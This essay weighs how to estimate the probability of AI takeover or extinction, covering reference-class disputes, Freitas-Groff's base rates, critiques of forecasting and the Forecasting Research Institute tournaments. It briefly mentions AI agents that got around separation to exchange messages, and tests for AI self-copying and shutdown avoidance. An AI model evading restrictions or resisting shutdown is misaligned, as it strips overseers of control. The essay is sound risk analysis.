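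The narrowest reference class for AI takeover is AI systems that were able to take over, and it has no members. A base rate therefore has to come from a broader class, such as inventions, intelligent species or predictions of doom, and each of these leaves out something that might matter as much as the tuberculosis does.

The philosopher Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that every major interpretation of probability has its own version of the problem, including the one that treats probabilities as degrees of belief. A person who reports a 2 percent degree of belief in takeover still had to decide which past cases were relevant.

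### Reference class tennis

The best-known argument about which class AI belongs to is between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson. In 2008 Hanson put advanced AI in a class with the few times growth suddenly became much faster. Animal brains doubled in size every 34 million years, the population of human hunters every 230,000 years, and the population of farmers every 860 years. The industrial economy now doubles about every 15 years. By Yudkowsky's account, Hanson inferred that the next such change would bring a doubling time of one or two weeks. Hanson expected people to find excuses for treating AI as an exception, as they had for internet companies.

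Even someone who accepts Hanson's reference class has choices to make. Growth became roughly 150, 270 and 57 times faster at the three changes, and dividing the economy's current doubling time of 15 years by those factors gives a new doubling time of 3 to 14 weeks. The quantity measured also changes across the series, from brain size to population to the size of the economy.

A blogger called taw preferred the class of beliefs in the coming of a new world, good or evil, and claimed that none of these had ever come true. Yudkowsky replied to both of them in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*. He wrote that if he had to choose a class, he would put AI with the great changes in how complex things get designed, alongside the origin of life and the arrival of human designers. That class suggests that people who expect little to change will look foolish. He called this exchange of classes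 "reference class tennis" and thought it pointless, because whatever happens, someone will be able to say afterwards that AI was like the origin of life, farming, or the apocalypse in the Book of Daniel.

Yudkowsky also revisited the experiments that support the outside view. In one, Japanese students expected to finish their essays 10 days before the deadline but finished one day before it. When asked when they had usually finished similar work, they correctly said one day before. He argued that in cases like this, each new essay is like another ball drawn from the same barrel, so the earlier essays tell us a lot about what to expect. The next essay resembles the past ones about as closely as they resemble one another. Self-improving AI does not resemble farming in this way, so the students' essays are no reason to trust a forecast that puts the two in the same class.

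Hanson replied in the comments that he had never tried to end the discussion with one projection, and had spent much time on Yudkowsky's detailed arguments. He described the inside and outside views as the ends of a continuum. An outside view uses categories that are easy to observe, such as doubling times, while an inside view uses deeper ones, such as "intelligence", and longer chains of inference. He suggested asking how well each category had worked for people who relied on it before.

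That suggestion is reasonable, but easily observed categories can also mislead people. In an older interview with AI Impacts, Hanson said that from an outside view the AI boom did not look different from earlier ones, and that human-level AI was probably at least a century away. The boom has since far exceeded any earlier one, although this doesn't settle when AI will reach human level.

Yudkowsky's more damaging point is his suspicion that people search for a class that supports what they already believe and then present the result as the outside view. Flyvbjerg recommends the method because it bypasses the forecaster's bias, but if the forecaster can choose among a dozen classes after seeing what each one implies, the bias affects the choice of class.

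### Freitas-Groff's six classes

One way to limit this is to collect many reference classes and publish the results for all of them. *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) does this for superhuman artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people in all areas. Freitas-Groff calls the work rough and non-academic, and says it involved many judgement calls.

He estimated the chance that such AI causes human extinction and the share of humanity's resources that it comes to control. The table shows his figures for the first fifty years, with his weighted averages in brackets.

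| Class | Chance of extinction | Share of resources | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly capable species | 0 to 67% (6.7%) | Almost 0 to 50% (6.0%) | Nearly all the harm comes from one species, humans |
| Known extinction threats | 0 to 0.056% (0.005%) | No estimate | Most of them have no aims |
| Governments and corporations | No estimate | 4.7% to 50% (20%) | They consist of people |
| Past inventions | 0.61% to 6.3% (3.9%) | 1.3% to 17.8% (13.7%), as the chance that an invention transforms the world | It is unclear which inventions to count |
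| AI systems to date | 0 to 0.10% (0.07%) | 34% to 69% | Very few deaths, and all from weak systems |
| Product defects | Almost 0 to 58.5% (2.3%) | No estimate | A faulty car is unlike a hostile AI |

Freitas-Groff gives newly capable species the most weight. After humans spread around the world, about half of megafauna species (large animals such as mammoths) died out. In the Americas and Australia, where humans arrived suddenly, 62 to 80 percent died out, compared with 11 to 26 percent in Africa and Eurasia. But humans are not the only intelligent species, and he knows of no other ape that has driven other species to extinction. He therefore also divides the 50 percent by eight, the number of living great ape species, to get about 6 percent, and by roughly 450, the number of primate species, to get 0.1 percent.

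So the extinction of mammoths supports an estimate of 50 percent or 0.1 percent, depending on whether the reference class is humans or primates. Someone who thinks a large lead in ability makes a newcomer dangerous will choose humans, since gorillas never had such a lead. Someone who thinks humans are peculiar in other ways will prefer the lower figure. We are also better placed than the mammoths in one respect, because people design AI systems, while mammoths had no influence on what humans were like.

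The figures for known extinction threats are far lower. The highest is an estimate of the chance that bioterrorists kill eight billion people, which assumes that attack sizes follow a particular statistical pattern. Most of the other threats are things like asteroids and exploding stars. Freitas-Groff thinks this class probably understates the danger from AI, because it is hard to kill everyone by accident and an AI system could do it on purpose. He adds that the class might instead overstate the danger, since scientists have studied asteroids much more thoroughly than AI takeover.

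Two of the other classes provide little information about extinction, and Freitas-Groff considers them the least informative of the six. AI systems had killed a few dozen people at most, so he had to fit curves to those deaths and extend them to eight billion. Most of the curves gave a zero chance of extinction, and the highest gave about 1 in 10,000 a year. None passed a statistical test of fit. For product defects, the highest figure is the share of car models that manufacturers recall within 50 years, and the lowest is the chance of dying from recalled meat.

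Governments and corporations are more interesting, because they combine many minds and can do things that no individual could. They control a large share of the world's wealth, but the people in them decide how to use it, and citizens pay taxes and employees work partly because they get something in return. It is hard to say how much of this would apply to AI systems.

### Reproducing one of the estimates

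The class of past inventions is the one that sceptics cite most often, and its lowest figure is easy to reproduce. Freitas-Groff went through a list of historic inventions and picked out those that might have looked like a threat to humanity's survival when they were new. He started from the Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior, which gives a chance of 0.5/(n + 1) after n trials without the event. The figure of 0.61 percent corresponds to 81 inventions:

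0.5 / (81 + 1) = 0.0061, or 0.61 percent

He also calculated that the risk per invention could be as high as 5.5 percent and still leave at least a 1 percent chance that all 81 would turn out harmless, so the record is less reassuring than it might sound.

The figure of 81 depends on how the inventions are counted. When Freitas-Groff grouped similar inventions together, he had only nine categories, and the estimate rose to 5 percent. A third way of counting implies about seven inventions and gives 6.3 percent. The estimate changed by a factor of ten even though the inventions were the same each time and none of them had ended humanity. It is also unclear whether these inventions count as trials at all. An invention that never had the power to end humanity, however alarming it looked at the time, is no evidence about whether an invention with that power would do so.

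### Two very different overall ranges

Freitas-Groff's estimates of the chance that AI causes extinction by 2070 range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how he combines the classes. His estimates of the share of resources that AI will control range from 5 to 60 percent.

The method of averaging alone changes the estimate roughly a hundredfold. His ordinary weighted average for extinction within fifty years is about 4 percent, while his geometric average, which multiplies the odds and takes a root, is about 0.03 percent. Suppose someone gives equal weight to newly capable species, at 6.7 percent, and known extinction threats, at 0.005 percent. The ordinary average is about 3.4 percent and the geometric average about 0.2 percent, because a very small number barely affects a sum but greatly reduces a product.

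For resources, his two averages are 16 and 26 percent, but the second looks like a mistake. The same calculation gives 0.8 percent for the first ten years and 3 percent for all time, and the fifty-year figure should lie between them. His average for AI's share of the economy, 30.5 percent, is also lower than the lowest figure in its range, so it is not in the table above.

The estimated probability is much higher for control of resources than for extinction, partly because control of resources has happened before. Humans have taken over much of the planet's land, and governments and companies hold much of its wealth. Several inventions have transformed the world, but none has ended humanity. AI also seems likely to do a lot of work that people do now.

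But the two ranges also measure different kinds of things. Extinction either happens or does not, whereas control of resources is a matter of degree, and people can grant it willingly. If a shipping company lets an AI system run its fleet and can switch the system off, AI controls those ships in Freitas-Groff's sense, but nobody has lost control of them. He expects the risk of humanity permanently losing its power to fall somewhere between the two ranges. That is plausible, since such a loss includes cases in which people survive, but none of his classes measures it directly.

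Freitas-Groff concludes that history is consistent with a risk in the single digits or low double digits. Only the extinction of the megafauna supports a figure above 50 percent, and a figure near zero has to rest mainly on asteroids and similar threats. He accepts that there is plenty of room for reference class tennis, but argues that the exercise at least shows which class a person must favour to reach a given number, and that a base rate should be only a starting point for discussion.

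### Failed prophecies and technology panics

Sceptics usually favour past predictions of doom, a class that is not among the six. Mueller's list of wars that never came, Shermer's "zero percent" and taw's class of new worlds all belong to it. A related class is panics about new technology, such as the 1950s fear that comic books were turning American children into criminals.

Many intelligent people have been certain that the end was near, often for reasons that sounded good at the time, and all of them were wrong. Given that record, someone who knows nothing else about a new prediction of doom should think it is probably false. How confident she can be that it is false depends on how the list of past predictions was made.

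People usually call a warning a panic only if it turns out to be wrong. British factory inspectors reported in 1898 that asbestos dust was harming workers, and in the 1920s American scientists warned that leaded petrol would poison the public. Both warnings were right, and neither appears on lists of technology panics. Suppose 50 out of 200 serious warnings about new technologies were correct. A historian who looks up "panics" will find only some of the other 150, and could wrongly conclude that such warnings are never correct.

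A sceptic can reply that asbestos did not threaten civilisation, and that predictions of the end of the world have failed every time. Both points are true, but anyone counting past predictions of human extinction would find only failures, because a correct one would have left nobody to count it. Long survival is still reassuring, as Thomas argued, but only about the dangers that people faced. Followers of the American preacher William Miller expected Christ to return on 22 October 1844 because of a calculation from the Book of Daniel. The failure of that prediction shows that their method was bad, but it has no bearing on whether people could control a machine that outplans them.

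Some predictions also did not come true because people acted on them. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that gases used in spray cans and refrigerators would destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. Governments agreed in 1987 to restrict those gases, which prevented the worst of the damage, so the warning should not count as a false alarm.

Other cases are harder to classify. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on the millennium bug, a fault in how computers stored dates, and little went wrong on 1 January 2000. But little also went wrong in countries that had spent far less, so much of the work may have been unnecessary. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. They did not, largely because farmers had better varieties of wheat and rice. Plant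 breeders had begun developing those varieties long before Ehrlich wrote his book, so his warning deserves no credit for them.

A sceptic estimating how likely AI takeover is may count averted disasters as disasters that did not happen. But a decision about whether to do anything to prevent takeover should depend on how often disaster would have followed if people had ignored the warning. That rate is certainly higher, though nobody knows by how much.

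Scott Alexander's 2022 essay *Heuristics That Almost Always Work* describes a different weakness of such rules. He imagines a security guard who hears noises at night. Whenever the guard checks, it is the wind, so he stops checking. He is right 99.9 percent of the time, but a rock painted with the words "it's only the wind" would be just as accurate and much cheaper. He is wrong only when there is an intruder, which is the only time a guard is needed.

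The guard says "wind" whether or not there is a burglar, so the likelihood ratio of his statement in Bayes' rule is 1. Anyone who already knew how rare burglaries are learns nothing from him. Similarly, when an expert who dismisses every prediction of doom dismisses AI takeover, we learn nothing about AI. His dismissal reflects only how rare dooms have been, which we already knew.

Alexander's argument does not raise the probability of a burglar above the base rate of 1 in 1,000, and the guard would be foolish to call the police at every noise. His best response depends on the costs. If a burglary would cost £50,000, the average loss from ignoring a noise is £50, so he should make a check that costs £5 of his time but not one that costs £200. Testing AI systems for dangerous behaviour is more like the £5 check, while halting all AI development would be a very expensive one. The essay alone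 is therefore not enough to justify a halt.

### Exempting AI from every class

Many people who worry about AI would reject all of these classes, arguing that nothing in history resembles a superintelligent machine. The unsigned essay *But AI is Different* (2026) treats this argument as the main weakness of their case.

In each of the essay's three examples, a sceptic cites a fact about the past, and a believer responds by imagining a future system to which it does not apply. When the sceptic points out that people have kept coerced populations under control for thousands of years, the believer replies that slaves had human goals and limited power, whereas a superintelligence would be more capable and more alien. When the sceptic says that neither humans nor chimpanzees single-mindedly maximise anything, the believer replies that a sufficiently intelligent system would find ways to do so.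 When the sceptic argues that a shortage of computing power limits how fast AI can improve itself, the believer replies that a smarter system would get around limits that we think are fixed.

According to the essay, believers place superintelligence outside any sample, assume that enough intelligence overcomes any obstacle, and describe the future system so vaguely that it can differ from past cases in whatever respect the argument requires. The skeptic's evidence then never counts, and nothing that present systems do can refute the believer's scenario. The essay argues that such a premise comes from reflecting on the concept of intelligence rather than from observation. Such a premise would also explain how well-informed people with the same facts can give probabilities as far apart as 1 and 50 percent.

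The essay adds that reasoning of this kind has a poor record. It quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel on the Russian revolutionaries, who argued fiercely about the working class and the laws of history but overlooked what now seems most important to economic development, such as dispersed knowledge and voluntary exchange. Historians with full archives still disagree about what ended slavery, so we should expect to do even worse at deducing the behaviour of a system that does not exist.

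This is a serious charge, and it fits some believers well. Someone who answers every historical comparison with "but it will be smarter than that" has stopped learning from history. But the essay's examples are weaker than they look. Enslaved people in Haiti rebelled in 1791 and had defeated their masters and a French army by 1804, so the record of control is not perfect. AI also already helps to build AI, though not yet alone.

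The best reply to the essay came from a commenter beneath it that identified itself as an autonomous AI agent called Luci and acknowledged having a stake. The commenter argued that if we know too little to say that AI is different from everything before it, we also know too little to say that it is relevantly the same. Including AI in a class with coerced populations takes as much theory as excluding it. On this view, the essay's argument leads to wide uncertainty, which is usually a reason for caution when the outcome could be disastrous.

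Another reader argued that nobody would conclude AI cannot automate all mental work just because electricity and television did not, since AI has a much clearer way to do it. He thought the history of technology was a good guide to how fast AI will spread through the economy, but saw no alternative to conceptual reasoning for questions such as whether humanity will lose its power.

Luci's reply does not rescue the believers' confidence, though. Wide uncertainty rules out 95 percent as firmly as it rules out 0.01 percent.

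An exemption can also be justified. Atomic bombs really were different from every earlier explosive, and physicists in 1945 could say how and by how much, because they could measure the energy that fission releases. Investors who said in the late 1990s that internet companies were different had no such measurement, and many of them lost money. A believer can meet the essay's challenge by naming the property that makes AI different and saying what we should observe if he is right. He might claim that capable systems find ways around restrictions. The agents that OpenAI tried to keep apart in July are some evidence for this, because they found a way to exchange messages. If much more capable systems stay within their restrictions for years, even when breaking them would help with their tasks, he should become less confident, since refusing to would be the mistake that the essay describes.

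### Testing a reference class

Transport planners have ways to tell whether a reference class is any good, so they don't spend their time arguing over which one to use. We can apply the same tests to the classes that people propose for AI.

The cases in a reference class should share a cause with the event in question. Past railways went over budget because their planners were optimistic or wanted the money, and the planners of the next railway will be much the same. For AI takeover, the relevant causes are steps 2 to 5 of the argument, such as conflicting aims and an advantage in ability. The spread of humans at the expense of other animals shares some of these causes. Past inventions share hardly any, since machines like the steam engine had no aims of their own. The Millerites' calculation shares none.

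Whoever proposes a reference class should also set the rule for including cases before knowing how they turned out. "Warnings that experts published about a new technology before 1980" is a fair rule because it includes warnings that proved right, such as those about asbestos, as well as ones that proved wrong, such as those about comic books. "Panics" is not a fair rule, because the word implies that the fears were unfounded. Freitas-Groff partly met this standard by starting from an existing list of inventions, but he then decided for himself which ones would have looked threatening, knowing that none had ended humanity. A simple check is to ask whether the person would still have proposed the class if it had supported the opposite conclusion.

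A reference class needs enough cases, and they must be reasonably independent. *The accuracy of hybrid estimating approaches?* identifies this as the main difficulty even in construction, where there are thousands of projects. The British figures for roads came from 172 projects. Hanson had four periods of growth, Yudkowsky had two great changes in design, and the species class depends almost entirely on one species. This test often conflicts with the demand for a shared cause, because the more closely the cases must resemble AI, the fewer there are.

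Finally, switching to another reasonable class should not change the answer much. A planner who mistook a railway for a road would add 15 percent to the budget instead of 40, a bad error but still better than adding nothing. A forecaster who switches from known extinction threats to newly capable species multiplies the average chance of extinction by more than 1,200. Anyone who hears a single base rate for AI takeover should therefore ask what the rate would have been with the next most plausible class.

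## Estimating the odds without a precedent

When reasonable reference classes give estimates that differ a thousandfold, one response is to stop asking for a number. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take roughly this view in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They argue that nobody's estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction is good enough for a government to act on, though they don't object to forecasting as research.

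### Three ways to justify a probability

A government that stops a company from publishing an AI model has to justify the policy to the people who lose by it. If the policy depends on a probability, the government has to explain where that probability came from. Someone who offers odds on the Kentucky Derby doesn't have to give reasons, because others are free to decline the bet. Narayanan and Kapoor think a forecaster has only three ways to convince a sceptic.

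The first way to estimate the odds is induction from past cases. An insurer's estimate of a driver's accident risk might change by 20 percent with a different choice of past data, which is accurate enough for selling insurance. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose research identified superforecasters, defends induction even for events that look unique. No country had left the euro when people wondered in 2015 whether Greece would, but a forecaster could look at failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced changes of currency. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that AI extinction is much less like any past event than a Greek exit was. In their view, extinct animals and the industrial revolution provide no evidence about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. That seems too strong for extinct animals, but estimates vary widely with the choice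 of past cases, which mostly supports their view.

A forecaster can also deduce a probability from a theory. In one story, Sherlock Holmes can put the chance of catching a suspect that night at exactly two in three because he has worked out that the man is searching a known set of plaster busts for a hidden jewel. Astronomers have such a theory for asteroids, but nobody has one for AI. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power human-level AI needs by assuming that it needs about as much as a brain, but even a correct estimate would leave open whether people could control that AI.

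That leaves subjective probability, where the forecaster reports a number without showing how she reached it. We can judge her only by her record, and Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that any record would help. If someone with a superb record on elections announced that aliens would land within a year, we would not believe her. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) made a related concession when they told critics that they had designed superforecasting to help intelligence analysts with questions that resolve quickly, and had never meant it to assess extreme risks.

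### Two forecasters and a hundred million questions

Rare events create a further problem, which Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate with two imaginary forecasters, F and G. Both know the true probability of every event they forecast, and those probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always reports the true probability. G does too, but never goes below 1 percent, so he gives 1 percent to an event whose real chance is one in a million.

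Under logarithmic scoring, a forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened, and scores closer to zero are better. A forecaster who gives rain a 90 percent chance scores −0.11 if it rains and −2.3 if it stays dry. G's habit barely lowers his score, because it affects only one question in a hundred, and when an event he put at 1 percent doesn't happen, he scores −0.01 instead of about zero.

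Narayanan and Kapoor roughly calculate that F's average lead is on the order of one ten-thousandth of a point per forecast, while luck moves individual scores by about 0.3. The effect of luck on the average shrinks only with the square root of the number of forecasts, so we would need something like a hundred million forecasts from each forecaster to have a 95 percent chance of seeing F ahead. Under the Brier score, which uses the squared gap between forecast and outcome, we would need about a trillion. They conclude that a forecaster could exaggerate rare risks enormously without anyone ever being able to tell from the scores.

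This result depends on F and G answering different questions, however, so that most of the difference in their scores is luck in which events happened. If they answered the same questions, that luck would largely cancel, and about 100,000 forecasts would be enough. If those questions covered only events with a true chance below 1 percent, about 1,000 would be enough. We could also detect G's error without comparing him with F. If he gives each of 300 independent events a 1 percent chance and is right, there is only a 5 percent chance that none of them happens.

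A forecaster's track record can in principle show whether they exaggerate rare risks, but it must include hundreds of forecasts about rare, independent events that resolve within a reasonable time. Few forecasters have such a record, and one based on floods and coups might not show how accurately they forecast AI risks.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. They add that scoring rules push an unsure forecaster towards the top of her range, since giving zero probability to something that then happens brings an infinite penalty. This last point is weaker, because someone who thinks the chance is equally likely to be 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100 should report the average, about 0.5 percent, which is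 already close to the top of her range. They mention reasons for underestimation too, but set them aside on the grounds that only people who want restrictions have to justify a number.

### In defence of numbers

Forecasters answer that people who avoid numbers usually use vague words instead. "Unlikely" can mean 20 percent to one person and 1 in 1,000 to another, and they may not discover that they disagree. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that would help "even if the risk is negligible", which is also a statement about probability, without a figure. They recount that Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15 percent. They take this as a sign that people cannot interpret such numbers, but others could see how odd her optimism was only because she gave a number.

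Numerical forecasts also let people track a changing situation. In the winter of 2021–22, some commentators confidently argued that Russia would invade Ukraine, and others that it wouldn't. The combined forecast on the website Metaculus was 34 percent in mid-December, 45 percent in late January and 70 percent by 11 February, and Russia invaded on 24 February. This is an encouraging example of forecasting an unusual event, though wars are common enough to learn from, and everyone found out within weeks who had been right.

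A reader of the essay made a more serious objection, that the uncertainty applies to both sides of the debate. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and likely to increase the risk of extinction. That is a forecast about the same unprecedented event, and it needs the same kind of support. They promise to argue for it in a later essay, but if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how anyone could know which policies raise it.

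Another reader thought the essay had relied too much on the numbers. A government needs to know how much a policy would change the risk, and a single figure for the chance of extinction combines the danger with people's expected response to it. If we were certain to deflect every dangerous asteroid, the chance of extinction by asteroid would be near zero, but cancelling the deflection programme would still be a terrible idea. We can at least estimate the asteroid risk if nobody intervened, but there is no such baseline for AI, because making a system do what people want is also part of making a product they will buy. This is a problem for anyone who quotes a single probability of doom, high or low.

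### The safe uncertainty fallacy

The economist Tyler Cowen argued in 2023 that nobody can foresee what AI will do, just as nobody foresaw what the printing press would do, and that we should therefore "take the plunge". Scott Alexander replied the same year in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The safe uncertainty fallacy is to reason that because a situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine.

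Alexander rejects three ways of arguing from the uncertainty to the reassurance. The first is that inventions have such a good record that only strong evidence should worry us. He answers with a rival base rate, that each more intelligent species in the human line wiped out the one before it, which would put the risk near 100 percent. (Palaeontologists would dispute the history, but he only needs it to show that different base rates give conflicting estimates.) The second is that extinction is just one of a hundred possible futures and so has a 1 percent chance, but anyone can make that figure as small as they like by inventing more harmless futures. The third is that an unproven danger can be treated as zero risk. Alexander's counterexample is from early 2020, when doctors said there was no evidence that the new coronavirus spread between people, but meant that nobody had studied it.

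Alexander is right that none of the three works. But he leaves unanswered a better argument in the passage he quotes from Cowen. Destroying is easier than creating, so a story in which everything ends is easier to tell than one in which a complicated society adapts, and people who reason about the future from scratch will tend to grow gloomier the longer they go on. This is a decent reason to suspect that long chains of argument about AI lean towards disaster. It justifies lowering an estimate of the risk by some unknown amount, but Cowen treats it as a reason to ignore the estimate.

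Alexander's rule for total ignorance is no better than the hundred futures. He says that a person who knows nothing about a claim should give it a 50 percent chance. If she knows nothing about how this century ends and divides the possibilities into "AI destroys humanity" and "it does not", the first gets 50 percent. If she adds a third possibility, "something else does", it gets 33 percent. The result depends on how she divides the possibilities, so ignorance alone doesn't justify any estimate, high or low. Alexander says he reached his own estimate of 33 percent for extinction through AI by thinking about the question a lot.

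### A low probability and no probability

"The probability is low" and "no probability is justified" have different consequences for policy, as some invented figures show. Suppose a government would treat the extinction of humanity as equivalent to a loss of $1,000 trillion, about $120,000 for each person alive. A programme to test AI systems costs $1 billion and removes 1 percent of whatever risk there is. It is worth the money if the risk is above 1 in 10,000:

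$1 billion ÷ (0.01 × $1,000 trillion) = 0.0001

A worldwide halt to advanced AI costs $10 trillion and removes half the risk. By the same calculation, the halt is worth the money if the risk is above 2 percent.

Someone who puts the risk at 0.4 percent should pay for the testing and oppose the halt. At 3 percent she should support both, and at one in a million neither. A person who thinks that no probability is justified cannot make this comparison, but she can ask what she would have to believe to support or reject each proposal. She has said that nobody can be confident about the risk, yet she would have to be confident that it is below 1 in 10,000 to reject the testing as a waste of money, and that it is above 2 percent to support the halt.

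Narayanan and Kapoor use a political principle to decide which side must prove its case. They argue that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so the burden of proof is on those who want the halt. The principle is attractive, though someone else might put the burden on companies that expose the public to a risk nobody can measure. Deciding who bears the burden of proof does not help us estimate how likely takeover is.

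They do favour precautions that are worth having at almost any level of risk. Closer monitoring of AI agents with internet access seems a fair example after July, because it would protect companies like Hugging Face even if takeover were impossible. They also warn against abusing calculations like the one above by counting everyone who might ever be born, which makes the loss so large that a minuscule probability justifies any expense. They compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal hell is enough reason to believe in God.

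### The tournament of 2022

The most thorough attempt to estimate the odds despite the lack of a precedent was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. Eighty superforecasters and 89 experts forecast alone at first, then worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and tried to persuade one another. The institute could not reward accuracy about the year 2100, so for distant questions it paid participants partly for predicting one another's forecasts.

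The table shows the median estimates for 2100. A catastrophe meant the death of at least a tenth of humanity, and extinction included a fall in the population to fewer than 5,000 people. A takeover that killed less than a tenth of humanity would count as neither.

| Outcome by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
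| Extinction caused by AI | 3% (AI experts) | 0.38% |

Individual estimates varied widely around the medians. A quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction through AI at 12 percent or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25 percent or less.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, few participants changed their minds, even among the most active and even with money offered for persuading others. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find this puzzling if the participants were weighing evidence as Bayes' rule requires. It is less puzzling if people look for confirmation of what they already think when any embarrassing result is far enough away. Consistent with this, the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the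 next few years. They also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

Participants have offered more ordinary explanations, such as tiredness and the difficulty of changing anyone's mind in a comment thread. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters.

The 3 percent also does not represent the view of AI experts in general. About 42 percent of the experts had been to a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long worried about AI, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. The wording of a question can also change the estimates. When the institute asked members of the public for odds, such as 1 in 1,000, instead of percentages, their estimates of extinction risk fell by a factor of about a million. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect on experts, most of whom had already thought about the subject, and on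 superforecasters, who are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but the tournament did not test it.

### Why the two groups disagree

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were not, to find out why they disagreed. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The worried participants were all experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, and by other effective altruists. Over eight weeks, the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical worried participant spent 31.

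At the start, the sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 0.10 percent, and the worried group's was 25 percent. By the end, the medians were 0.12 and 20 percent. The discussion accounted for little of this small convergence. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had started to take notice after the release of GPT-4.

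Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was not the main problem. Both sides also expected powerful AI. The sceptics gave a 90 percent chance, and the worried group 88 percent, that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95 percent of economically important mental work. The two groups largely agreed about step 1 of the takeover argument and disagreed about the rest, including how often AI systems would develop dangerous aims, how hard it is to kill everyone and how well society would respond.

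Much of the gap came from different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, which makes the sudden end of humanity unlikely. The worried group started from the fate of large mammals after humans arrived. These are two of the competing reference classes in the AI debate, and the groups did not settle which was better in eight weeks of discussion. The worried group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics wanted to see AI systems doing dangerous things.

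The institute asked both groups to find questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find AI systems capable of things like copying themselves and avoiding shutdown. Learning the answer was expected to shrink the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Other questions mattered a lot to only one side. The institute gives the example of a sceptic whose estimate is 1 percent and who would raise it to 3.4 percent if some event happened and lower it to 0.4 percent if it did not. Such events would barely change the worried group's estimates.

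The groups' forecasts were closer for longer periods. When the question covered the next thousand years and a wider range of disasters, including a collapse in human well-being, the sceptics put the probability at 30 percent and the worried group at 40 percent. The typical sceptic expected that in about 2450 AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, and the typical worried participant expected this in 2045.

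Few of the sceptics thought their low numbers were a reason to relax. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another thought a 1 percent chance of losing most of humanity warranted the same policies as a 25 percent chance. Anyone who cites superforecasters to show that AI takeover is not worth worrying about draws a conclusion that several of these sceptics rejected.

### How the forecasts have turned out

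By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability each group had assigned to the AI progress that later occurred.

| What AI achieved | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
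| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more than the experts. We can use this to test the two groups' views of AI progress. If the four results were one surprise, the groups' average probabilities would give a likelihood ratio of about 2.5 in the experts' favour. If they were four independent surprises, we could multiply the probabilities, and the ratio would be about 65. The results all came from the same few years of progress in the same kind of system, so the ratio is probably much closer to 2.5.

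The groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. One reason is that both overestimated progress in green technology, the opposite of their mistake about AI. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected more progress in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on carbon capture. Their better result on AI may therefore partly reflect a habit of expecting fast change in their own field.

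Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two simple formulas, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend. Many of the questions were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, so expecting little to happen was a good strategy overall, although it worked badly for the questions about AI.

The Forecasting Research Institute has continued to survey experts and superforecasters about AI. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* (2026) reports low median forecasts for AI's performance on a test of hard programming problems, although a quarter of the superforecasters expected AI to solve at least 60 percent of them by 2030. In a survey that spring, described in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), both groups expected AI to have more impact than they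 had expected nine months earlier.

### Fast progress and low estimates of takeover

These misses are evidence against using base rates such as "AI has always been overhyped" and "not much changes in three years" to forecast AI. Both summarise a real record, but people who relied on them in 2022 were badly surprised. Some of the low estimates of extinction risk rest on the same assumption of slow change. The sceptics in the follow-up study thought AI would very probably outperform people at nearly all mental work by 2100, but did not expect it to displace humans as the main force in the world for another 350 years. Anyone who expects such a long gap mainly because the world usually changes slowly should now be less sure of it.

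But the low estimates could be right. Most of the disagreement was about what happens after powerful AI arrives, and a mathematics medal has little bearing on whether an AI system would seek power or could keep it. The superforecasters also considered faster progress in a survey after the tournament. Their median estimate for human extinction by 2100 was 1 percent if AI able to replace human labour arrives by 2070. The same people had put extinction through AI at 0.225 percent without that assumption. So a superforecaster who became certain that such AI was coming could raise her estimate only about fourfold, to 1 percent.

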